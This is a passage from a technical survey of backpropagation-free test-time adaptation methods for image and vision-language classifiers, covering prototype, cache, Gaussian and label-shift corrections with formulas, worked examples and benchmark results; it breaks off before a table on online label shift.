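The first term is the noise in a vote among $k$ neighbours. The second reflects how far away the neighbours are, with $r_s$ for source samples and $r_t$ for stored test samples. Here $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ measure how well source and test data cover the space around each test point. A larger $k$ reduces the noise but brings in more distant neighbours. If test data cover that space better than source data do, storing test samples can tighten the bound.

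The bound needs four assumptions:

- source and test data both cover the neighbourhood of every test point, with densities that are neither too high nor too low;
- the probability of a label changes smoothly from point to point;
- few points lie close to the boundary where both classes are equally likely, with a larger $\beta$ meaning fewer such points;
- the pseudo-labels of stored test samples are correct on average, so that they match the true label probabilities.

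Zhang and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that AdaNPC stores only confident predictions. But the assumption rules out the main risk, and the proof uses pseudo-labels of 0 or 1. If images with certain features belong to class 1 only 70% of the time, a classifier that always predicts 1 for them gives them an average pseudo-label of 1, not 0.7.

The bound is also of little use for features of realistic size, so the case for AdaNPC depends on experiments. With 10 neighbours and 50,000 source samples, $(k/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.014 in two dimensions but 0.996 in 2,048, the size of a ResNet-50 feature. A hundred times as much data would reduce the 0.996 only to 0.994.

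In those experiments, AdaNPC was between 1.0 and 1.2 points more accurate than T3A on PACS, VLCS and two other datasets with batches of 32. Its accuracy was the same with batches of two. Its largest advantage came when the domain changed in small steps, which Zhang and colleagues tested by adapting a model to handwritten digits rotated in steps up to 75 degrees. At the last angle, AdaNPC improved on the unadapted model by more than 50%, while T3A and TENT improved on it little or did worse. AdaNPC also stayed accurate on the original domain because it keeps all the labelled source features.

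Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing those features for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes 2.44 GB of memory, but this allows only one byte for each of the 2,048 numbers per image. At 32 bits per number, the total would be 9.8 GB. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) uses prototypes instead of nearest neighbours because of the memory required. The source data may also be private or unavailable.

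### OFTTA: correcting the features first

Better templates cannot fully compensate for badly shifted features. AdaNPC reduced a ResNet-50's average error on four kinds of blur from ImageNet-C from 83.8% to 74.8%, but recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics reduced it to 72.9%. The gap was wider on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, where *TTVD* (2024) reports an error of 40.3% for T3A and 27.5% for recomputed statistics.

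*Optimization-Free Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Person Activity Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two corrections in a method called OFTTA, which recognises activities such as walking or falling from wearable sensor and smartphone data. People differ in build and habits, so a model trained on some people often does worse on others.

OFTTA blends source and test-batch statistics differently at each depth. In a network with $n$ batch-normalisation layers, the source statistics at layer $i$ have weight

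$$\alpha_i=\lambda^{\,n-i},\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

With three layers and $\lambda=0.3$, the weights are 9%, 30% and 100%. The reasoning is that early layers respond to short stretches of the signal, which vary between people, while deeper layers cover the whole movement and depend more on the activity itself. OFTTA then builds prototypes much as T3A does, but compares them with the features by cosine similarity. Better features should also improve the pseudo-labels, and therefore the prototypes.

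Wang and colleagues tested OFTTA on three datasets, holding out one person at a time. It was more accurate than the other adaptation methods they tried, including T3A and TENT, and it needs no backward pass. They assume that the mix of activities is the same in training and testing, but this assumption fails when a person walks for several minutes at a time.

### Confident mistakes

Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm if they are random and equally common in both directions. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the mean features of two classes, and suppose that a share $e$ of each support set comes from the other class. Then

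$$\mu_A-\mu_B=(1-2e)(m_A-m_B).$$

The direction is unchanged, so for any $e$ below one half, the two prototypes give the same decisions as they would with perfect labels. With $e=0.2$, the difference between the scores is 40% smaller, which affects confidence but not accuracy.

Real mistakes are rarely so evenly distributed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misleading cues can produce wrong predictions with low entropy. If a model has learned to associate snow with wolves, it may confidently label many huskies as wolves but few wolves as huskies. The wolf prototype then moves towards huskies while the husky prototype stays put. A stricter entropy threshold may make this worse, since the images with the strongest misleading cue are the most likely to pass it. Some data may also have no single correct label, as *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* notes of ambiguous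 emotions.

AdaNPC is more prone to repeating errors than T3A because it labels new samples by vote and then lets those samples vote on later ones. However, a person can spot some errors by inspecting the neighbours that voted. In one case, it classified a giraffe with low confidence because most of the nearest images showed people or dogs in similar poses. A person could remove such neighbours from the vote.

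T3A filters features by entropy but not by age, so when conditions change, confident features from an earlier domain can stay in a prototype indefinitely. This may help explain why, in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), T3A was the only method that did not significantly improve on the source model in continual adaptation.

Several recent methods limit the influence of pseudo-labels. TACT, Liu and colleagues' trimming method, adjusts the existing weight vectors without pseudo-labels. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also starts from the classifier weights, and finds that updating from these initial prototypes works better than updating from the most recent ones. *BP-TTA* argues that adjusting only the classifier is too limited when conditions keep changing, so it uses prototypes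 to guide changes to the features.

### Several clusters and too few samples

Prototypes can fail even with perfect labels if a class has no single centre. Suppose that half of the class A images have the feature $(1,0)$ and half have $(0,1)$, while class B lies between them at $(0.8,0.6)$. The prototype of A is $(0.5,0.5)$, which gives every A image a score of 0.5. B's prototype gives them 0.8 or 0.6, so the classifier assigns every A image to B. Voting among the nearest neighbours would classify them all correctly. Niu and colleagues note in their survey that prototypes are compact and work well when classes form coherent clusters, whereas stored samples preserve more detail but need more memory and can include noisy neighbours.

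Prototypes also need enough samples of every class. Suppose fog adds the same vector $\Delta$ to every feature vector. If class A has many test samples and class B has none, only A's prototype contains the shift. Ignoring the scaling to length 1, A's score rises by about $\Delta^{\top}h$ on every foggy image, including images of B. If both prototypes contained the shift, this term would cancel. A rare class can therefore lose accuracy because the common classes have adapted.

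*Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026) requires at least five samples per class. It builds the prototypes in advance from a pool of unlabelled images and freezes them, so later mistakes cannot change them. Its confidence threshold is $2/C$ for $C$ classes, twice the probability of a uniform guess. This is a strict 67% for three classes but only 2% for 100, so with many classes the filter may let most mistakes through. Related methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, face the same problem. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) weights features by confidence, and *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) warns of bias from small samples and overconfident early predictions.

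With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, filling every support set with 20 test features takes at least 20,000 images, and many more if some classes are rare or the model seldom predicts them. Until then, some prototypes are averages of test features and others are still source weights. The full sets take up 61 MB if each feature has 768 32-bit numbers. Computation time also increases: Zhang and colleagues measured T3A at 1.7 milliseconds per image on PACS, which has seven classes, and 18.5 on ImageNet. AdaNPC's time rose from 1.6 to 22.2 milliseconds.

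### Damage to calibration

Replacing the weights can make confidence much less reliable even when accuracy does not fall. Niu and colleagues found that T3A had an average expected calibration error of 26.8 percentage points with ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, compared with 10.5 for the unadapted model. T3A's error ranged from 6.1 points on reduced contrast to 42.0 on frosted glass.

One likely cause is the length of the vectors. Training sets both the length and direction of each weight vector, and the lengths affect how far apart the logits are. T3A discards these lengths. In the three-image example, the original weights have length 4 and the prototypes about 0.95. The second image stays in class B, but the probability of that class falls from 99.6% to 77%. In another network, the same change could make predictions overconfident, depending on the original lengths.

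Multiplying all the logits by one positive constant changes the model's confidence without changing any prediction, and *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* includes such a constant. But a single constant cannot correct the differences between corruptions, and choosing it well requires labelled data or an assumption about the model's accuracy.

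## Caches and Gaussian class models for vision-language models

T3A's prototypes start as classifier weights learned from labelled images. With a vision-language model such as CLIP, the initial prototypes can come from text, so a user only has to name the classes. Several backpropagation-free methods use the test stream to improve on these text prototypes. Some store test features, while others estimate the distribution of each class's features.

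### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its own caption similar features, and makes mismatched pairs less similar. To build a classifier, the user writes a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the prompt for class $c$ into a vector $t_c$, and the image encoder turns an image into a feature $h$. Both have length 1, so their dot product is their cosine similarity, and CLIP computes

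$$p_c=\frac{\exp(t_c^{\top}h/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(t_k^{\top}h/\tau)}.$$

This is a linear classifier whose weights are the text features divided by a temperature $\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 become logits of 30 and 28, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. A small shift in the image feature can therefore change the prediction.

The wording of the prompts also affects accuracy. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reports CLIP's accuracy without adaptation on ten datasets that cover subjects such as flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images. CLIP averaged 63.6% with a single plain prompt, 65.6% with a set of handwritten templates, and 67.8% with class descriptions written by GPT. The 4.2-point gain from better text alone is about as large as the gain from many adaptation methods. Unless another network is named, the results below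 are for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 vision transformer as its image encoder.

### TDA: votes from two caches

TDA, which Karmanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores a few test features for each class and lets them vote on later images. The positive cache contains images that CLIP classified confidently, along with their pseudo-labels. The negative cache contains uncertain images, with labels marking classes whose scores should be lowered. In the form given by *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the new logits are

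$$z_c=z_c^{\text{CLIP}}+\sum_{i\in\text{pos}}A(h^{\top}q_i)\,\ell_{ic}-\sum_{j\in\text{neg}}A(h^{\top}q_j)\,\ell_{jc}.$$

Here $q_i$ is a stored feature and $\ell_{ic}$ is its label for class $c$, which is 1 or 0 in the positive cache. The function $A$ gives similar images more weight. A common choice is $A(s)=a\,e^{-b(1-s)}$, where $a$ sets the strength of the votes and $b$ sets how quickly they weaken as similarity falls.

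Suppose CLIP gives an image a logit of 25.0 for class A and 25.5 for class B. The positive cache contains two A images, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new image, and one B image with a similarity of 0.6. With $a=2$ and $b=5$, the A images add $2(e^{-0.5}+e^{-1})=1.95$ to the logit for A, while the B image adds only 0.27 to the logit for B, so the prediction changes from B to A. If the two A images had wrong pseudo-labels, the same additions could turn a correct prediction into an error.

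The cache helps little until it contains enough images. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* found that cache-based methods overtook unadapted CLIP only after more than 1,000 images. *Test-time Alignment-Enhanced Adapter for Vision-Language Models* (2024) criticizes TDA for correcting the logits but leaving the text features unchanged.

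### PTA: one running prototype per class

PTA, the method proposed in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, replaces the stored images with a single visual prototype $v_c$ for each class, which starts at zero. Every test image updates every prototype, in proportion to how strongly CLIP associates the image with that class. If $s_c$ is CLIP's probability for class $c$, then

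$$\beta_c=1-e^{-s_c/\lambda},\qquad v_c\leftarrow(1-\beta_c)\,v_c+\beta_c h.$$

PTA then combines the visual prototype with a second prototype $a_c$, which starts as the text feature $t_c$:

$$a_c\leftarrow(1-w)\,v_c+w\,a_c.$$

It compares the image with each $a_c$ by cosine similarity, applies a softmax, and adds the resulting probabilities to CLIP's own. It then predicts the class with the largest sum.

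With the standard settings of $\lambda=20$ and $w=0.01$, an image with a probability of 90% for class A and 10% for class B replaces 4.4% of A's visual prototype and 0.5% of B's. When the developers used the probability itself as the update weight, without this smoothing, a confident image replaced nearly the whole prototype, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

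The formula also implies that the old content of a class's PTA prototype keeps a share of $e^{-S/\lambda}$ after later images have added a total probability of $S$ to that class. With $\lambda=20$, this share falls to one half when $S$ reaches about 14. This can happen after 14 images of the class that are classified with certainty, or after 1,400 images of other classes that are each assigned a 1% probability of belonging to it. A long run of images from other classes can therefore pull a prototype away from its own class.

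PTA has no confidence threshold, so confident mistakes enter the prototypes. To test the effect, its developers reordered the stream to start with images that CLIP had misclassified with more than 80% confidence. Average accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 69.9%. The stream still contained the same mistakes, so this result shows that their timing matters little, but not that they are harmless.

### ADAPT: a Gaussian for each class

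A prototype describes where a class is centred but not how its features vary. ADAPT, from *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, models both. It assumes that the features of class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The log-likelihood of an image is then

$$\log p(h\mid c)=-\tfrac12(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)+\text{constant}.$$

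Expanding the product gives

$$-\tfrac12h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h+\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\text{constant}.$$

The first term and the constant are the same for every class, so they cannot affect which class wins. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule adds nothing that differs between them either. What remains is a linear classifier:

$$g_c=w_c^{\top}h+b_c,\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

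If the class frequencies $\pi_c$ were known but unequal, the score would need an extra $\log\pi_c$ term. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel and the boundaries between classes would be curved.

Dividing by the covariance reduces the influence of directions that vary widely within every class. Suppose class A has mean $(1,1)$ and class B has mean $(-1,-1)$, both with variances of 4 and 0.25 along the two axes, and features are not scaled to length 1. The feature $(-3,\,0.5)$ has a dot product of −2.5 with A's mean and 2.5 with B's, so plain prototypes assign it to B. The Gaussian classifier has weights of $(0.25,4)$ for A and $(-0.25,-4)$ for B, which give scores of −0.9 for A and −3.4 for B. It assigns the feature to A because the first coordinate varies too much within each class to be strong evidence.

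### Estimating the means and covariance without labels

ADAPT keeps up to 16 test features for each class, choosing those for which CLIP's prediction had the lowest entropy. If $\hat y_{jc}$ is CLIP's probability that stored image $j$ belongs to class $c$, the estimated mean is

$$\mu_c=\alpha\,\frac{\sum_j\hat y_{jc}h_j}{\sum_j\hat y_{jc}}+(1-\alpha)\,t_c,$$

where the sums run over the images stored for that class. The derivation gives an $\alpha$ that grows as evidence accumulates, but the experiments fix it at 0.9.

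For the covariance, ADAPT pools the differences between stored features and their class means. CLIP's features have 512 dimensions, so the resulting matrix has no inverse when there are only a few stored images. ADAPT therefore uses

$$\Sigma^{-1}\approx d\,\bigl[(N-1)\,\Sigma+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,I\bigr]^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of stored images, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ the sum of the variances. When $N$ is small, the second term dominates and the method treats all directions alike. As images accumulate, the measured covariance has more influence.

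The final probability also includes CLIP's prediction $\hat y_c$ and a similarity vote from the stored images:

$$p_c\propto\hat y_c\,\exp\Bigl(g_c+\sum_{j\in B_c}\max(0,h^{\top}h_j)\,\hat y_{jc}\Bigr),$$

where $B_c$ is the set of images stored for class $c$. ADAPT therefore combines a Gaussian classifier with a cache.

Experiments that removed parts of ADAPT show that its cache of stored images matters most under natural shifts, which were tested on ImageNet and four variants such as sketches and artistic renditions. Average accuracy on these datasets was 59.1% for CLIP, 64.9% with the cache but no updates to the Gaussians, and 66.5% for the full method. On ImageNet-C, the cache alone gave 25.1%, slightly below CLIP's 25.5%, and updating both the means and the covariance raised accuracy to 28.6%.

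Sharing one covariance matrix across classes is also important. With a separate matrix for each class, accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 70.9% to 53.8%, below CLIP's 66.7%, because each class had too few images for a reliable estimate. The developers checked the Gaussian assumption by running normality tests on small random subsets of feature dimensions, and at least 92% of the tests showed no significant departure from normality. But with about 50 images per class, such tests can miss real departures. The developers acknowledge that the model may not capture classes with several clusters.

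### Accuracy, speed and memory

ADAPT's main results use class descriptions written by GPT, whereas the CLIP baseline's results are consistent with a plain prompt. The table also gives ADAPT's accuracy with simpler text. In all these experiments, images arrive one at a time.

| Test data | CLIP | TDA | ADAPT, plain prompt | ADAPT, handwritten templates | ADAPT, GPT descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
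| ImageNet and four natural shifts | 59.11% | 65.01% | 64.70% | 66.51% | 66.53% |
| ImageNet-C | 25.50% | 28.34% | 27.52% | 28.44% | 28.56% |
| Ten specialised datasets | 63.45% | 67.53% | 67.43% | 67.62% | 70.76% |

On the ten specialised datasets, ADAPT gained 7.3 points over CLIP with GPT descriptions but only 4.0 with a plain prompt. TDA scored 67.53% on these datasets with handwritten templates, and ADAPT scored only 0.1 points higher with similar templates. The choice of text made less difference on the natural shifts and on ImageNet-C. The order of the images had a modest effect. ADAPT's accuracy on the natural shifts fell to 65.4% when the images with the least confident predictions came first.

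*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* reran TDA and ADAPT on the ten datasets with PTA's templates. It also measured speed and memory use on ImageNet with one RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Method | Ten datasets | Images per second | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 65.64% | 89.3 | 732 MiB |
| TDA | 67.97% | 44.6 | 762 MiB |
| ADAPT | 68.74% | 12.9 | 892 MiB |
| PTA | 69.38% | 81.8 | 744 MiB |

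PTA was the most accurate and ran at 92% of CLIP's speed because it has no stored images to search. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, it raised accuracy from 59.2% to 62.3%. All three methods needed far fewer computing resources than TPT, which tunes the text prompt by gradient descent for each image. TPT processed 1.1 images per second and used almost 20,000 MiB of memory.

Much of the improvement came from a single dataset, EuroSAT, which contains satellite images in ten classes. TDA raised accuracy there from 47.7% to 62.5%. On the other nine datasets, the average gain was 0.9 points for TDA, 1.7 for ADAPT and 2.6 for PTA.

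On ImageNet and its four natural variants, PTA and ADAPT both averaged 65.6% and TDA 65.0%, compared with 59.1% for CLIP. The CLIP figure matches its accuracy with a plain prompt, so these gains probably include the effect of better text. On ImageNet-C, PTA's developers measured small gains, from 25.7% for CLIP to 25.8% for TDA and 26.3% for PTA. ADAPT's developers report a much larger gain for TDA, 2.8 points rather than 0.1.

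### Tests with the same prompts and images

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 adaptation methods for vision-language models, including TDA but not PTA or ADAPT. It gave every method the same plain prompt and image order. On the ten specialised datasets, TDA raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.3%, which is most of its usual gain. On ImageNet and its four variants, TDA raised accuracy only from 59.1% to 60.6%, although other papers report 65.0% for it on the same data.

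Altered copies of the test images may explain much of this difference. Sheng and colleagues note that only some methods use such copies, and they ran TDA without them. In their tests, DMN, another memory-based method, averaged 59.7% with one version of each image and 64.0% with many altered copies, so nearly all of its gain on ImageNet and its variants came from the copies rather than from storing earlier images.

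TDA also raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 CLIP models already fine-tuned with labelled data, from 56.2% to 58.4% for one with learned text prompts and from 36.2% to 39.9% for one trained to resist deliberately altered images. Mixing images from unknown classes into the stream reduced TDA's accuracy with the ordinary ResNet-50 version by only 0.35 points.

However, TDA made the model's confidence less reliable. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, it increased expected calibration error from 5.7 to 9.2 percentage points on the ten datasets and from 6.1 to 11.5 on ImageNet and its variants. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which they found across the adaptation methods they tested.

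In one test, TDA took 73.9 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 70.5 for CLIP. In the PTA paper's test on 50,000 images, TDA ran at half CLIP's speed. The slowdown in the shorter test was probably small because TDA's caches are still mostly empty after only 1,000 images from 1,000 classes.

Sheng and colleagues ran each method with the settings its developers recommended, so their benchmark does not show how the methods would compare with equal tuning. Choosing settings without test labels remains an unsolved problem. PTA's developers used one pair of settings for all their main experiments, which left less room for tuning to individual datasets.

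### Few classes and correlated streams

A user may list a hundred possible classes when only three are present. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, found that this can do more damage than adaptation usually repairs. Their own method, StatA, fits a Gaussian to each class, as ADAPT does, but it processes a whole batch together. It starts from CLIP's predictions and then alternates between two steps:

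1. It updates each image's class probabilities using the Gaussians, CLIP's original prediction and the probabilities of similar images.
2. It updates the mean and variances of each class from the images assigned to it.

The difference lies in how the text limits the second step. If $n_c$ images currently belong to class $c$ and their mean is $m_c$, StatA sets

$$\mu_c=\frac{n_c}{n_c+\alpha}\,m_c+\frac{\alpha}{n_c+\alpha}\,t_c,\qquad\alpha=1.$$

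This has the same form as Schneider and colleagues' blend of batch-normalisation statistics. The text counts as one extra image, so a class with no images keeps its text prototype, and a class with nine images gets 90% of its mean from them. The variances follow a similar rule.

The table compares StatA with TransCLIP, which also fits Gaussians but does not tie their parameters to the text. The figures are averages over ImageNet and the ten specialised datasets.

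| Images processed together | Classes present | CLIP | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 1–4 | 65.2% | 38.9% | 70.4% |
| 64 | 5–25 | 65.2% | 42.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 65.2% | 56.5% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 65.2% | 64.4% | 69.0% |
| Whole dataset | All | 65.2% | 70.3% | 69.9% |

TransCLIP was slightly better when every class was present but lost 26 points when the batch contained only a few classes. Zanella and colleagues explain that fitting Gaussians in this way favours groups of equal size, so images tend to spread into classes that are absent. On ImageNet, CLIP took six seconds to process 1,000 images, and StatA added 0.1 seconds.

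Zanella and colleagues also tested streams in which neighbouring images tend to share a class, using batches of 128. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* later ran PTA under the same protocol.

| Correlation between neighbouring images | CLIP | TDA | PTA | StatA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 65.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Medium | 65.2% | 67.1% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
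| High | 65.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Classes arrive one after another | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 69.1% |

TDA's gain over CLIP fell from 2.5 to 1.4 points as correlation increased, but its average accuracy never dropped below CLIP's. Accuracy collapses on similar streams when batch-normalisation statistics are recomputed. TDA's decline is much milder, probably because its predictions still include CLIP's own logits. StatA did better on correlated streams than on nearly random ones, where its ImageNet accuracy was 66.2%, below CLIP's 66.6%.

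PTA's accuracy hardly changed with the order of the images, but its developers had changed its settings for this test to $\lambda=1000$ and $w=0.001$. With $\lambda=1000$, the old content of a prototype falls to one half only after a total probability of about 693, instead of 14 before the change. Slower updates protect the prototypes during long runs of one class but delay the response to new conditions. The developers acknowledge that outdated information can slow adaptation to sudden changes, and suggest forgetting it faster or resetting the prototypes. A user would need to know in advance whether to expect long runs of one class or sudden changes.

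Neither of these stream comparisons included ADAPT. Its average accuracy on natural shifts varied by only 0.06 points across ten shuffles of the stream, but this test, like DUA's, does not cover streams sorted by class. ADAPT may be more vulnerable than StatA when a class has few examples, because stored images always get 90% of the weight in the class mean, even if there is only one.

StatA did worse than CLIP on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C in tests by ADAPT's developers. When each method could use the whole test set, StatA scored 22.4%, CLIP 25.5% and ADAPT 30.3%. The text can keep a class with few images from drifting, but it contains no information about how noise or blur has moved the image features.

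## Correcting output probabilities and logits

A method can also correct only the predicted probabilities, without changing the features or the classifier. This works when an interface returns nothing but the probabilities, and for decision trees as well as neural networks. Most such corrections address label shift.

### Prior correction

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $y$ on the test data as

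$$p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{p_T(x\mid y)\,p_T(y)}{p_T(x)}.$$

Under label shift, $p_T(x\mid y)$ equals $p_S(x\mid y)$, which Bayes' rule turns into $p_S(y\mid x)\,p_S(x)/p_S(y)$. Substituting this gives

$$p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\cdot\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}\,p_S(y\mid x).$$

The first factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the reweighting by class-frequency ratios introduced earlier, known as prior correction. On the logits, this means adding the logarithm of the ratio:

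$$z_c\leftarrow z_c+\log p_T(c)-\log p_S(c).$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of A and B gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but only 20% of the test images are A. The ratios of test to training frequency are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for B. Multiplying the probabilities by these ratios gives 0.24 and 0.64, which normalize to about 0.27 and 0.73, so the prediction changes from A to B. The correction raises the threshold for predicting A from 50% to 80%, so it changes only uncertain predictions. If the model gives an image a 99% probability of A, the corrected probability is still 96%.

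Subtracting $\log p_S(c)$ without adding $\log p_T(c)$ is called logit adjustment. It treats all test classes as equally common and needs no test data.

### Estimating class frequencies without labels

The class frequencies in the test data are usually unknown, and counting the model's predictions gives a biased estimate of them. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of A images but also labels 20% of B images as A. If 20% of the test images are A and the rest are B, the classifier labels $0.9\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=34\%$ of them as A.

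Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, remove this bias with a method called BBSE. Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, so the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same too. In the example, the true share of A is therefore $(0.34-0.20)/(0.90-0.20)=20\%$. With more classes, the calculation becomes

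$$\hat\pi=C^{-1}\hat\nu.$$

Here $\hat\nu$ contains the share of test images that the classifier assigns to each class. $C$ is the confusion matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of class $j$ images that the classifier labels as $i$. Developers measure $C$ on labelled source data held out from training.

BBSE assumes that the shift is a pure label shift, that every test class occurs in the source data, and that $C$ has an inverse. The classifier can be inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate unstable. If it labelled only 55% of each class correctly, the divisor in the example would fall from 0.7 to 0.1, and a sampling error of one percentage point would become an error of ten. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same dependence. With $n$ labelled source images, $m$ test images and $k$ classes, the estimated ratios $\hat w$ satisfy, with high probability,

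$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix weighted by the source class frequencies. A classifier that cannot tell two classes apart has $\sigma=0$, and the method fails.

Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the classifier happened to label only 15% of a batch as A, the estimated share of A would be −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero. They then retrained the classifier on source data weighted by these ratios, but the ratios also work in prior correction, which requires no retraining.

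Another difficulty arises when a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, which leaves a row of zeros in $C$. In that case, $C$ can be computed from average predicted probabilities instead of hard predictions. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the result a soft confusion matrix and also describes a variant of BBSE that penalises ratios far from 1. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) develops a Bayesian version of BBSE.

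Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002, needs no confusion matrix. It works as follows:

1. Start with the source frequencies, $\pi_c=p_S(c)$.
2. Correct the probabilities of every test image with the current estimate:

$$r_{ic}=\frac{p_S(c\mid x_i)\,\pi_c/p_S(c)}{\sum_k p_S(k\mid x_i)\,\pi_k/p_S(k)}.$$

3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, $\pi_c=\frac1N\sum_i r_{ic}$.
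4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a model trained on balanced classes gives four test images probabilities of 90%, 30%, 20% and 10% for class A. The average, 37.5%, is the first estimate of class A's share of the test data. Correcting the original predictions with this estimate and averaging them again gives 31%. Repeating this with each new estimate gives 28%, and the estimate eventually settles at about 24%. The first image's probability of being A falls from 90% to 74%.

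Each round increases the likelihood of the test data, or leaves it unchanged once the estimate has settled. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_i\log\sum_c\pi_c\,\frac{p_S(c\mid x_i)}{p_S(c)}.$$

This is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of $\pi$, so it is concave and has no inferior local maximum where the procedure could get stuck.

The maximum can still be a bad estimate when there are few images. With a single image, EM usually ends up giving one class a frequency of 100%. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by adding a fixed number of imaginary examples to each class in step 3. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes a simpler safeguard from a method that also updates weights. The safeguard averages the predicted probabilities over the batch and smooths each class's average $\hat p$ to $(\hat p+\gamma)/(1+\gamma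 K)$ for $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\gamma=0.1$, a class absent from the batch gets a frequency of 5%, and one that fills the whole batch gets 55%.

### Calibration and shifted inputs

EM and prior correction both treat the model's outputs as true probabilities, regardless of how the frequencies used for prior correction are estimated. Suppose the correct source probabilities in the first example are 0.6 and 0.4, but an overconfident model reports 0.95 and 0.05. Multiplying by 0.4 and 1.6 then gives A a corrected probability of 83% instead of 27%, so the prediction stays A when it should change.

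A developer can reduce this error before deployment by fitting a temperature $T$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class on labelled source data:

$$p_c\propto\exp\left(\frac{z_c}{T}+b_c\right).$$

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that the constants matter, because a temperature alone can leave some classes systematically too probable. With this calibration, EM gave the best results in experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and eye scans. BBSE also benefited but usually did not outperform EM. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* notes that BBSE can outperform EM without calibration.

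Even if a classifier is calibrated on source data, prior correction can make its predictions worse when the inputs change. The classifier in the earlier example labels 90% of A images and 20% of B images as A. Suppose the test classes are balanced, but fog reduces these rates to 60% and 10%. The classifier now labels 35% of the images as A, so BBSE estimates that only 21% are A. Prior correction then lowers the probability of A, even though the classifier was already missing too many A images.

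The predictions alone are not enough to detect this mistake, because a real label shift could also produce 35%. Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses the inputs or features and requires stored source data. If the shift is a pure label shift, source features weighted by the estimated ratios should have the same distribution as the test features, apart from sampling error. They also advise correcting only after a statistical test has found a change in the predictions, since an unnecessary correction can damage a good classifier.

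### Class frequencies that keep changing

Disease rates vary with the season, so a single estimate may not stay accurate. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies the inverse confusion matrix to one prediction at a time. In the example with rates of 90% and 20%, an image labelled A gives an estimate of 114% for the share of A, and an image labelled B gives −29%. Neither share is possible, but if 34% of the images are labelled A, the estimates average to the correct 20%.

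It is hard to decide how far back to average. Wu and colleagues tried the whole history, fixed windows, and gradient descent on the class weights. The gradient descent adjusts only one weight per class, so it needs no backward pass through the network. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-18 on 100,000 CIFAR-10 samples. At one extreme, 55% of the images were dogs, and at the other, 55% were cats. In both cases, each other class made up 5%. The last row is for a simpler model that sorted 58,437 computer science papers, in order of submission, into 23 subject categories.

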